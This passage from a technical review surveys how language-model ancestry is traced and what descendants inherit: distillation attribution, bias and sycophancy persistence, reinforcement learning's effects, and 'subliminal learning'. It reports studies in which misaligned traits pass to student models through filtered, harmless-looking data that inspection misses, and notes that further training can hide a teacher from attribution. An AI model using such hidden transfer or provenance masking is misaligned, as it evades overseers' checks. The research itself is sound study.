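This tree has no direction, because the common ancestor could lie anywhere on it. If A were B's parent, A's branch would have length zero, but noisy measurements make a zero-length branch hard to distinguish from a short one.

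If we replace D with M, a merged model whose weights are the average of B's and C's, M is 2.5 from B, 2.5 from C and 4.5 from A. The totals become 7.5 for AB and CM, 11.5 for AC and BM, and 14.5 for AM and BC. The two larger totals are no longer equal, so no tree fits these distances. A program that has to return a tree will still pair A with B and M with C, and its tree will omit M's descent from B.

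### Trees without the weights

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, build trees from outputs alone, using a measure from population genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and a model's possible continuations as variants of that gene. If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is how often the first model continues prompt $g$ with $a$, the distance between two models is

$$D = -\log \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g,a} P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

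Suppose the first model continues a single prompt with "so" 80% of the time and "then" 20% of the time, while the second model uses each word half the time. The fraction is 0.86 and the distance is 0.15. In practice the method uses 128 prompts and samples each 32 times, or 4,096 short queries per model.

Yax and colleagues tested the method on five descendants of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model, none of which descended from another. It recovered the known tree exactly from mathematical prompts. With programming prompts, it got the branching right but misplaced the root. They then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, and most families formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and Falcon were more mixed together, but the researchers note that some of these models had trained on versions of the same web archive, Common Crawl. Models can therefore cluster because they share training data, even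 if they are not related by descent. The distances between models also predicted about half the variation in benchmark scores, even for families left out when fitting the predictions, so they partly measure ability.

The method has two further limits. It places every model at the tip of a branch, even when one is the ancestor of others in the sample. Many closed models are also available only through chat services that add hidden text to the prompt, so the models being compared are not all continuing the same text.

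Ogawa and colleagues recover direction by using probabilities instead of sampled text. Fine-tuning on a task makes its examples more probable, and later descendants tend to keep some of that increase. For each task $\tau$, let $\delta_\tau(f \to m)$ be the average rise in log-probability per token from model $f$ to model $m$. The score for $f$ being the parent of $m$ is

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)}, |\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

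where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest rises and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest value. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only. Suppose a developer trains a base model R on mathematics to make G, then trains G on translation to make C, and the rises are 0.8 and 0.5. As a candidate parent of C, G scores 0.5 and R scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The reverse claim, that C is the parent of G, scores −0.5. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

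The team tested this on 25 families of seven or nine models that it had trained itself. The share of models given the correct parent was:

| Method | Using the training examples | Using similar unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every model is a child of the base model | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| The score above | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Comparing the sets of tasks each model has learned | 0.84 | 0.50 |

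The second column matters more for most investigations, since outsiders seldom have the training examples. In the families built on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the score's accuracy on unseen examples was only 0.23, worse than assuming that every model was a child of the base model. It is better to use the weights when they are available, since a tree built from the distances between models' weights recovered every link in all 25 families, although without directions. *MoTHer*, an earlier method that Ogawa and colleagues describe, adds directions based on changes in the distribution of the weights.

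These results also depend on the generous assumptions that the investigator knows the base model and all the training tasks, that there are no merges, and that no intermediate model is missing. If G were missing from the example, the algorithm would have to attach C directly to R, and an investigator would then credit C's own training with everything that G had learned. Developers often keep intermediate models private, so this mistake is likely in practice.

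### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

A distilled student may pick up its teacher's sentence patterns. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace each word of a response with its part of speech and count sequences of three to five parts of speech. They average these counts over many prompts to profile each candidate teacher. Qwen-3-8B, for example, often writes "let me" followed by a verb, while Llama 3.3 uses numbered step headings.

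Some candidates write in such an ordinary style that almost every model looks close to them. The researchers correct for this by comparing the student with the other candidates:

$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

Here $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between the student's response to prompt $i$ and teacher $T$'s profile, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance for the other candidates on that prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the most likely teacher, and the method can return no answer if the runner-up's score is too close.

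The researchers tested the method on twelve public models that various groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1. It identified R1 from among ten candidates for all twelve, on four sets of prompts. In a controlled test with 38 small students, it identified the right teacher for 33. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, it never identified another model as the teacher.

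The method for identifying a student's teacher from a list of candidates is much less reliable when the list includes the teacher's relatives. For seven models trained on R1's text, it identified R1 every time from the original ten candidates, but only once after the team added six other models that had learned from R1. Another method, which compares the student with its own checkpoint from before distillation, still got six of the seven right. But it did badly on conversational prompts and needs a checkpoint that outsiders may not have.

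Training on a second teacher's responses can also hide the first teacher. Jang and colleagues gave students another round of SFT on a different model's responses. A quarter of the way through that round, the method identified the new teacher in all 36 runs. In a separate set of 18 runs, they removed the new teacher from the candidates. The method still identified the old teacher in all 18 runs after 2% of the second round, but in only six by the end, which is no better than guessing among three candidates. Failure to find a teacher is therefore not evidence that a developer never used it.

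No improvement in the method can fully solve this problem. If two possible histories lead to similar outputs, any test based on outputs alone has an accuracy of at most $(1 + d)/2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two output distributions. With $d = 0.1$, the limit is 55%.

### What is known about real families

The largest survey of model families is still Laufer's study of Hugging Face. It counted 191,072 recorded fine-tuning links, or about one for every ten models. These links form 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Some lines go back nearly 40 generations, counting only the first-listed parent of any merged model. Most families are far wider than they are deep. The study found almost 120 million pairs of siblings, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tuned model.

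Several recorded properties change in a consistent direction from parent to child. The licence changes in 15% of cases, usually from a company's restrictive terms to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. The listed task changes in 23%. Children list fewer languages than their parents and move towards English only. Their model cards are about half as long, and around 30% of derivative models have cards that mention automatic generation. These are changes in what developers write about their models, so they do not show whether behaviour changed too, and a model labelled English-only may still answer in French.

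*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) has newer figures, based on downloads instead of the number of models. Models derived by supervised fine-tuning account for 21% of downloads, those derived by continued pretraining for 16%, and quantised copies for 4%. The study reports 7% for models with two or more rounds of derivation, but its breakdown of second rounds adds up to 16%, so the 7% may cover only longer chains. Either way, most downloads go to models with short recorded histories.

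Recorded links also understate how closely models are related. Laufer and colleagues place the 0.5- and 1.8-billion-weight versions of Qwen1.5 in separate families because the platform lists each as its own base model. Distillation links are missing unless a developer recorded them. Merges are still much rarer than other kinds of derivation, but the researchers expect that if merging becomes common, nearly every model on the platform could end up in a single network.

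## What fine-tuned models keep from their base model

Proving that one model descends from another doesn't show which behaviours it inherited. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists five things a fine-tuned model can inherit from its base model: knowledge, a tokenizer (the fixed scheme for cutting text into tokens), associations and cultural defaults, hidden contents such as memorised data, and a licence. The tokenizer nearly always stays the same, because a model with a new one would have to relearn its input layer. Opinions and habits are easier to change, so only an experiment can show whether they persist after fine-tuning.

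### Crossing two base models with two datasets

Suppose a fine-tuned model's estimates rise when the prompt mentions an irrelevant large number. This tendency could come from the base model, the fine-tuning data or chance. To separate the effects of base and data, an investigator can fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets and measure all four results. The scores in this table are invented, and zero would mean that the irrelevant number has no effect:

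| Invented scores | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Base B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.19 | |

Switching the base changes the average score by 0.26, while switching the dataset changes it by 0.06, so the four models group by base. Switching the dataset changes the score by 0.10 for base A but only 0.02 for base B. That would make sense if fine-tuning brought out a tendency that A already had and B mostly lacked.

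The investigator repeats each fine-tuning run with different seeds to rule out chance. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, one run per combination gives each of these average differences a standard error of 0.05, so an effect of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. Three runs per combination reduce the standard error to 0.03.

### Thirty-two cognitive biases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used this design, which they call cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations, and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Three seeds per combination gave twelve models, which they tested for 32 biases.

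Each test compares a neutral prompt with one designed to trigger a bias. For example, one prompt asks what share of a factory's testing equipment to allocate to a project, while the other first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the bias that people show. These are some of the averages over three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
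|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

The framing effect (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) clearly depend on the base model. Mental accounting (treating money differently according to its label) does not clearly depend on it. The fine-tuning dataset reverses the sign of this bias in OLMo and has a smaller effect on it in T5.

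To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured distances between models. On average, models with the same base were 11% closer together than models with different bases, while sharing a dataset brought models only 4% closer. A clustering algorithm given the scores for individual scenarios, but not the models' origins, separated the models by base with only two exceptions.

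The base mattered more than the dataset, but the groups overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.10, grouping by dataset 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Seeds also had large effects on some biases. Three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. The researchers' conclusion that pretraining is the main source of these biases is reasonable for the overall pattern but unsafe to apply to a single bias in a single model.

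The set-up may also have increased the base model's influence. The team used LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Heavier fine-tuning might have changed the models more. To check this, the team looked at six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral by updating all the weights. These also grouped by base model, but two of the three Llama models had been trained on the ShareGPT dataset and two of the three Mistral models on Tulu-2, so base and dataset partly coincided.

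"Pretraining" here covers every difference between OLMo and T5, including size and architecture. A crossed design with two existing base models can therefore show that the choice of base model matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

### Social biases

There is less evidence that social biases survive fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues say that recent work suggests they do, and cite *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues. That study tested 131 CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. It measured whether a model represents one group, $X$, as closer to pleasant things than another group, $Y$:

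$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over both groups}}$$

Here $s$ is an item's average similarity to pleasant words or images minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The pretraining dataset was the best predictor of $d$. Architecture, number of weights and dataset size had no significant effect. Models had some of the highest bias scores when another neural network had selected their training data for quality.

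These results are good evidence that the choice of pretraining data affects social bias. But they cannot show that the bias persists through fine-tuning, because Ghate and colleagues compared models with different pretraining and did not measure bias in the same model before and after fine-tuning.

For language models, *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that imbalances in how pretraining data represents social groups strongly influence a model's behaviour, and that models amplify these imbalances. The cross-tuning experiment is the right kind of test for persistence, but its results on social bias are inconclusive. Average stereotyping scores were close to zero in all four combinations. In-group bias, a preference for members of one's own group, was positive in all four but did not vary consistently with either the base model or the dataset. OLMo scored 0.14 when tuned on Tulu-2 and 0.31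 on the other dataset, while T5 scored 0.49 and 0.19 respectively.

### How far siblings diverge

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open lineages through 741 checkpoints. They measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. Several of the lineages branch from a shared base, so comparing them can show how much the descendants of one base differ, which comparing two bases cannot.

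Each test begins with a short story, such as one whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. They run each story twice, once with the verdict "wrong" and once with "acceptable". The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark. The researchers measure sycophancy as how much more often the model abandons the verdict after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

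Most of the lineages were sycophantic before post-training. In the smaller Olmo 3, sycophancy rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction-style data. Post-training mostly adjusted the sycophancy already present in these lineages, though people often blame preference tuning for it. The median change from base to released model was only 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

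Post-training had much more influence on which stories a model gave way on. For each released model, Huang and Cai tried to predict the effect of pressure on each story from an earlier checkpoint. They first used only that checkpoint's answers without pressure, and then added its responses to pressure:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with both}}{\text{squared error with unpressured answers alone}}$$

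A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the checkpoint's responses to pressure added nothing to the prediction. For six released models that had siblings, the model's own checkpoint after preference tuning scored at least 0.85, compared with at most 0.44 for the best sibling and 0.15 for the base. On the peanut story, disagreement raised Hermes 3's chance of dropping its verdict from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's assistant, which comes from the same Llama 3.1 base, rose from 49% to 60%.

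The exceptions were five Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. The base scored between 0.33 and 0.94 for these models, so its pattern can partly persist when developers skip SFT and preference tuning.

Ancestry could still matter substantially despite the low scores for bases elsewhere, because $I$ leaves out whatever a model's unpressured answers predict. Within a single model, those answers account for a median of 71% of the variation between moral stories. A base could shape that larger part without raising its score.

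These results are also compatible with those on cognitive biases. Itzhak's team compared models with very different bases, so any effect of ancestry would probably be visible. The sibling models that Huang and Cai compared have the same base, so their differences must come from later training or chance. How much of a behaviour seems to come from the base therefore depends on how much the compared models differ in their bases and in their later training.

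### Does post-training select or create?

Researchers disagree about what post-training does, and some think it mostly selects or strengthens what pretraining built. Itzhak and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prakash and co-workers, which found that fine-tuning enhanced existing circuits for entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where). They also cite LIMA, a model that showed strong abilities after fine-tuning on 1,000 good examples. In 2023 Jain and co-workers argued that fine-tuning typically makes small changes and leaves the model's underlying abilities intact. Jiaming Ji and co-workers later found that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour when they are trained further.

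The other view is that post-training can build something new. Wang and co-workers (2025), whom Itzhak's team also cites, found that fine-tuning can substantially alter a model's circuits, depending on how complex the task is and how well the base model already did it.

The best test case is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It plainly raises scores, but researchers dispute whether the trained model can solve problems that its starting model could not. The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

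$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a starting model succeeds 40% of the time on half the problems in a test and 2% of the time on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it succeeds 90% of the time on the easier half and never on the harder half. The scores would be:

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

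In this invented example, the trained model is more than twice as good on the first attempt, but it can solve only half as many problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

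A model given many attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. It had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was properly reasoned. The starting model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained one, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned methods from DeepSeek-R1's text that the base lacked.

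### Why reinforcement learning depends on the starting model

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why reinforcement learning tends to stay within a model's existing range. In a common method, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The size and direction of the update depend on its advantage:

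$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one solution out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others each get about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will get all eight wrong in 85% of groups.

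Cai and colleagues worked around this by giving the model a few teacher-written solutions to problems near or beyond its limit before each round of reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the new methods may have come from the teacher, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce them on its own.

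In a controlled study, *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems solved by working forwards, by working backwards, or by a mixture of the two, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on both methods learned which one suited each type of problem and became better at using it. The models fine-tuned on only one method never acquired the other, and their accuracy on harder problems levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning.

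### What the gains consist of

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from and divided each gain in first-attempt score into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means answering within a token limit, and reliability means being right more often once finished. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model finished but got wrong in all eight.

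With token limits of about 4,000 or 8,000, finishing accounted for 82% of the combined change in finishing and reliability. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mainly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these results held up after more attempts or a close reading.

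The low figure for reach depends partly on how Yang defined it. One of the models, ProRL v2, reaches 6.7 points if problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish are also counted. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, many of them by distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model, given 64 attempts per problem, could solve all 29 of the school mathematics problems that reinforcement learning had apparently taught it to solve. This is weaker support for selection than it sounds, because the base model already solved those problems 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt. The problems had looked too hard for the base model only because the ordinary test records a model's single most likely answer. The paper also found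 that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself.

### Evidence that training can build new methods

The main reply to Yue's team is that the reinforcement learning they studied was too short and too narrow. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ProRL team argues that models can discover new solutions if they are given unfamiliar tasks and enough training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes ProRL's gains on tasks the base model did badly on, such as puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. In the paper's own experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning in stages reached 100% on a family of artificial problems designed to require new strategies.

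*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, gives the most informative evidence that reinforcement learning can create new strategies. They trained a model with four billion weights to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find valid short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. It also applied the shortcuts it had learned to a type of problem that had never required them in training. But when the researchers varied pretraining in a smaller set-up, new strategies emerged only if pretraining had organised basic skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could compress.

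No number of failed attempts can prove that the starting model lacked a solution. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be zero. Fine-tuning that raised a 0.3% chance to 20% would multiply it by nearly 70. Whether to say that this selects an existing solution or creates a new one is partly a choice of words.

It is more useful to ask whether the individual steps are new. Yang examined 26 steps that separated a trained model's right answer from its starting model's wrong one, and found all of them somewhere in the starting model's other attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise think that the starting model has weak components, which reinforcement learning builds into reliable strategies. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. For most of the public models tested on mathematics, training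 is better described as selecting from what the starting model could already do. The good evidence for new strategies comes mainly from artificial tasks and longer or staged training. The largest models in Yue's and Yang's comparisons had 32 billion weights, so neither study shows what happens in the largest commercial models.

### Counting families instead of models

Findings about descendants can look better supported than they are when the models tested are closely related. Jang and colleagues looked for DeepSeek-R1's style in two models distilled from it and twelve public models descended from those two. They tested each model with two sets of prompts and found the style in all 28 tests. The style can evidently survive further training, but the 28 results are not independent because the models all trace back to two parents with the same teacher.

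If $n$ siblings' scores all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as this number of independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between siblings is $\rho = 0.5$, twenty of them count as about 1.9 independent models, and adding more cannot raise this above 2. Siblings' errors can be strongly related. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tests models on obscure facts, found that variants of the same base tend to give similar wrong answers. Two unrelated models might both know an easy fact, but they are less likely to give the same wrong answer.

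This problem affects several of the results above. Yang's 20 trained models came from seven starting models, and reliability appeared to contribute more to the gains than finishing did. When Yang allowed for chance differences between the seven starting models, the two ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Ghate's team had 3,406 measurements, but the models came from 26 datasets, so its finding about filtering is based on far fewer independent cases.

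The cross-tuning study's significance test is less reliable because it shuffled labels among individual models. Runs that differ only in their seed share both a base and a dataset, so the main experiment effectively has four combinations. Four combinations can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so grouping by base would come out best a third of the time even if neither base nor dataset mattered. The replication with Llama 2 and Mistral helps, but the case for pretraining would be much stronger with six or eight bases.

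Shared data can bias the comparison in either direction. Separately trained base models may share many web pages in their training data, which would make ancestry look less important than it is. Overlap between fine-tuning datasets makes later training look less important than it is. Tulu-2 includes data from both Flan and ShareGPT, so the datasets overlapped in both cross-tuning comparisons.

The test prompts can also create or hide a resemblance. Base models often can't follow the chat format that assistants use, so Huang and Cai gave every checkpoint plain lines marked "User" and "Assistant". For some released models, including the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct, the results agreed less well with those from the model's own chat format. Part of the difference between a base model and its descendant may therefore come from how each handles the prompt.

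Comparisons with unrelated models help test claims of inheritance. Huang and Cai tested whether the base's internal activations helped predict which stories a released model would give way on, beyond what the base's answers showed. For the larger Olmo 3 models, adding the base's activations removed a further 17% to 18% of the prediction error. Activations from unrelated models removed up to about 11% in some comparisons, and the uncertainty ranges for the bases extended down to that level. Much of the apparent inheritance could therefore be shared by language models in general.

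## What models pass on through the text they generate

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it naturally keeps some of the parent's behaviour. In distillation, a student usually gets only text from its teacher, and developers can filter that text before training the student on it. Yet in several experiments, students still picked up a teacher's preference or bad habit after researchers had removed every visible example of it.

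### A preference carried by numbers

The best-known experiment is by Cloud, Le and colleagues, whose *Subliminal Learning* (2025) later appeared in *Nature*. They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any output that broke a strict number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. The fine-tuned copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did.

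Fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's taste in animals, so the researchers trained a control copy on numbers written without the owl instruction. Students whose teachers had been given the instruction still preferred owls more than the control did. The researchers found similar effects with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code instead of numbers. In a more worrying version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless, but the student trained on it still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Neither manual inspection nor a language model asked to look for the traits reliably found them in the data. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

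The size of the effect depends on the model and the trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adapted the owl experiment to a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Their student models mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers to questions about choosing an animal, while the original model never did so in 300 answers. The researchers also note that only some animals transferred in Cloud's tests of this model.

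Cloud and colleagues found that transfer depended on which model the student started from. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Transfer also occurred in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If transfer required a common starting point, it could help outsiders establish whether closed models are related by descent.

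### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share their teacher's starting weights. The argument is short if we assume that the student trains on the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both begin at weights $\theta_0$, and that training has since moved the teacher by a small update $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on some input change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ moves the student by

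$$\Delta_S \approx \alpha J^{\top} J \Delta_T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \alpha \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student cannot have moved against the teacher's update, because the product on the left would then be negative. If the teacher's update came from training it to love owls, the student's step cannot make the student worse by the measure used in that training. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

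Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's update was (2, −1) in some small unit. If the output on an unrelated input rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight, the teacher's output is higher by 2 − 1 = 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the student moves by (0.1, 0.1). Its second weight moves in the wrong direction, but the dot product of its step and the teacher's update is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so on balance it moves towards the teacher. Suppose a student with different starting weights faces the same gap, but its output falls with the first weight and rises with the second. It moves by (−0.1, 0.1), which gives a dot product of −0.3, so it moves away from the teacher.

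The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text. It also allows the student not to move at all, which would happen if the effects of the teacher's two weight changes on the output cancelled out. In the main owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from an instruction, so its weights were the same as the student's and there was no update for the student to follow. The theorem makes the result less mysterious, but it does not predict how strong a language model's preference for owls will become.

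### What in the numbers carries the trait

Zur and co-workers proposed early on that some number tokens are linked to animal tokens, so that making the number more probable also makes the animal more probable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and co-workers then showed that transfer continues without the linked tokens. They traced the signal to a sparse set of "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might agree on most of a list of numbers but differ on whether the next number is 384 or 391.

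Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how a student turns it into a liking for owls. Blank and colleagues explain this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_x\big[h(p_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(p_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

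where $h(p,x)$ is the model's activation after it reads instruction $p$ and number task $x$. The trait instruction might be "You love cats." The vector therefore captures how the instruction shifts the model's internal state on average, even when the task has nothing to do with cats.

When Blank and colleagues removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had the instruction. When they added the vector to a model without the instruction, its students acquired the preference. Fine-tuning also moved the students' activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing the change along that direction removed more than half of the behaviour.

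The explanation is that adding the vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the altered numbers. A student with the same internals can best imitate those numbers by shifting its activations in the same direction, which brings back the preference. In a different model, the same numbers may correspond to another direction. Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo's vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

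Their account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, they found a correlation of 0.75 between how well the vector alone could make Qwen prefer an animal and how often students learned that preference. The vector had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student learned to prefer them. The account is incomplete, though, because adding the student's vector to Qwen did not reproduce the full preference for cats.

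*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students gain related traits along with the teacher's, in recognisable clusters, so an investigator should not assume that only the intended trait transfers. Transfer usually takes tens of thousands of examples, which *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) explains by treating the student's task as recovering a hidden vector from noisy evidence. Errors that are barely noticeable in a single update can dominate the direction the student eventually learns.

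Researchers disagree about how far the effect depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it in language models only with LoRA and with optimisers that scale each weight's step separately. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced transfer in a small Pythia model by updating all its weights with plain gradient descent. LoRA is therefore not always necessary, though it may still explain why the effect is easy to find in larger open models.

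### Students with a different ancestry

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need a common starting point. They fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models to favour an animal, trained students on their numbers under many different settings, and compared the students with controls. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those successful runs:

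| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

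All the rates were far above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia but not in OLMo. Among pairs of OLMo models trained on different data, 37% of runs beat every control whether or not the models shared starting weights, and the median increase was slightly smaller when they did. In both families, transfer was strongest when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Cloud's comparisons used far fewer runs and could easily have missed an increase of one or two points. Some of the increases in Pythia may be larger than ordinary distillation would produce, because the strongest transfer between different models often came after such long training that the students got worse at predicting text.

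Tang and colleagues also found a mistake in the PolyPythias collection. The three runs meant to differ only in their starting weights all had the same ones, so the team had to train its own. Any earlier study that used those three runs to separate the effects of starting weights and data order needs checking.

Results in larger models fit this pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Skills may be harder to pass on between model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model was trained to count letters and then answered ordinary instructions. Students from the same base that were trained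 on those answers improved at counting letters by 17 to 33 percentage points, depending on the set-up. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Part of the signal in the small models was fairly simple. Tang and colleagues took number lists from the original model and replaced every number with a random one, using only the frequencies with which the biased teacher began its lists with each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud's team had found that shuffling numbers across responses sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so what carries the signal seems to differ between models.

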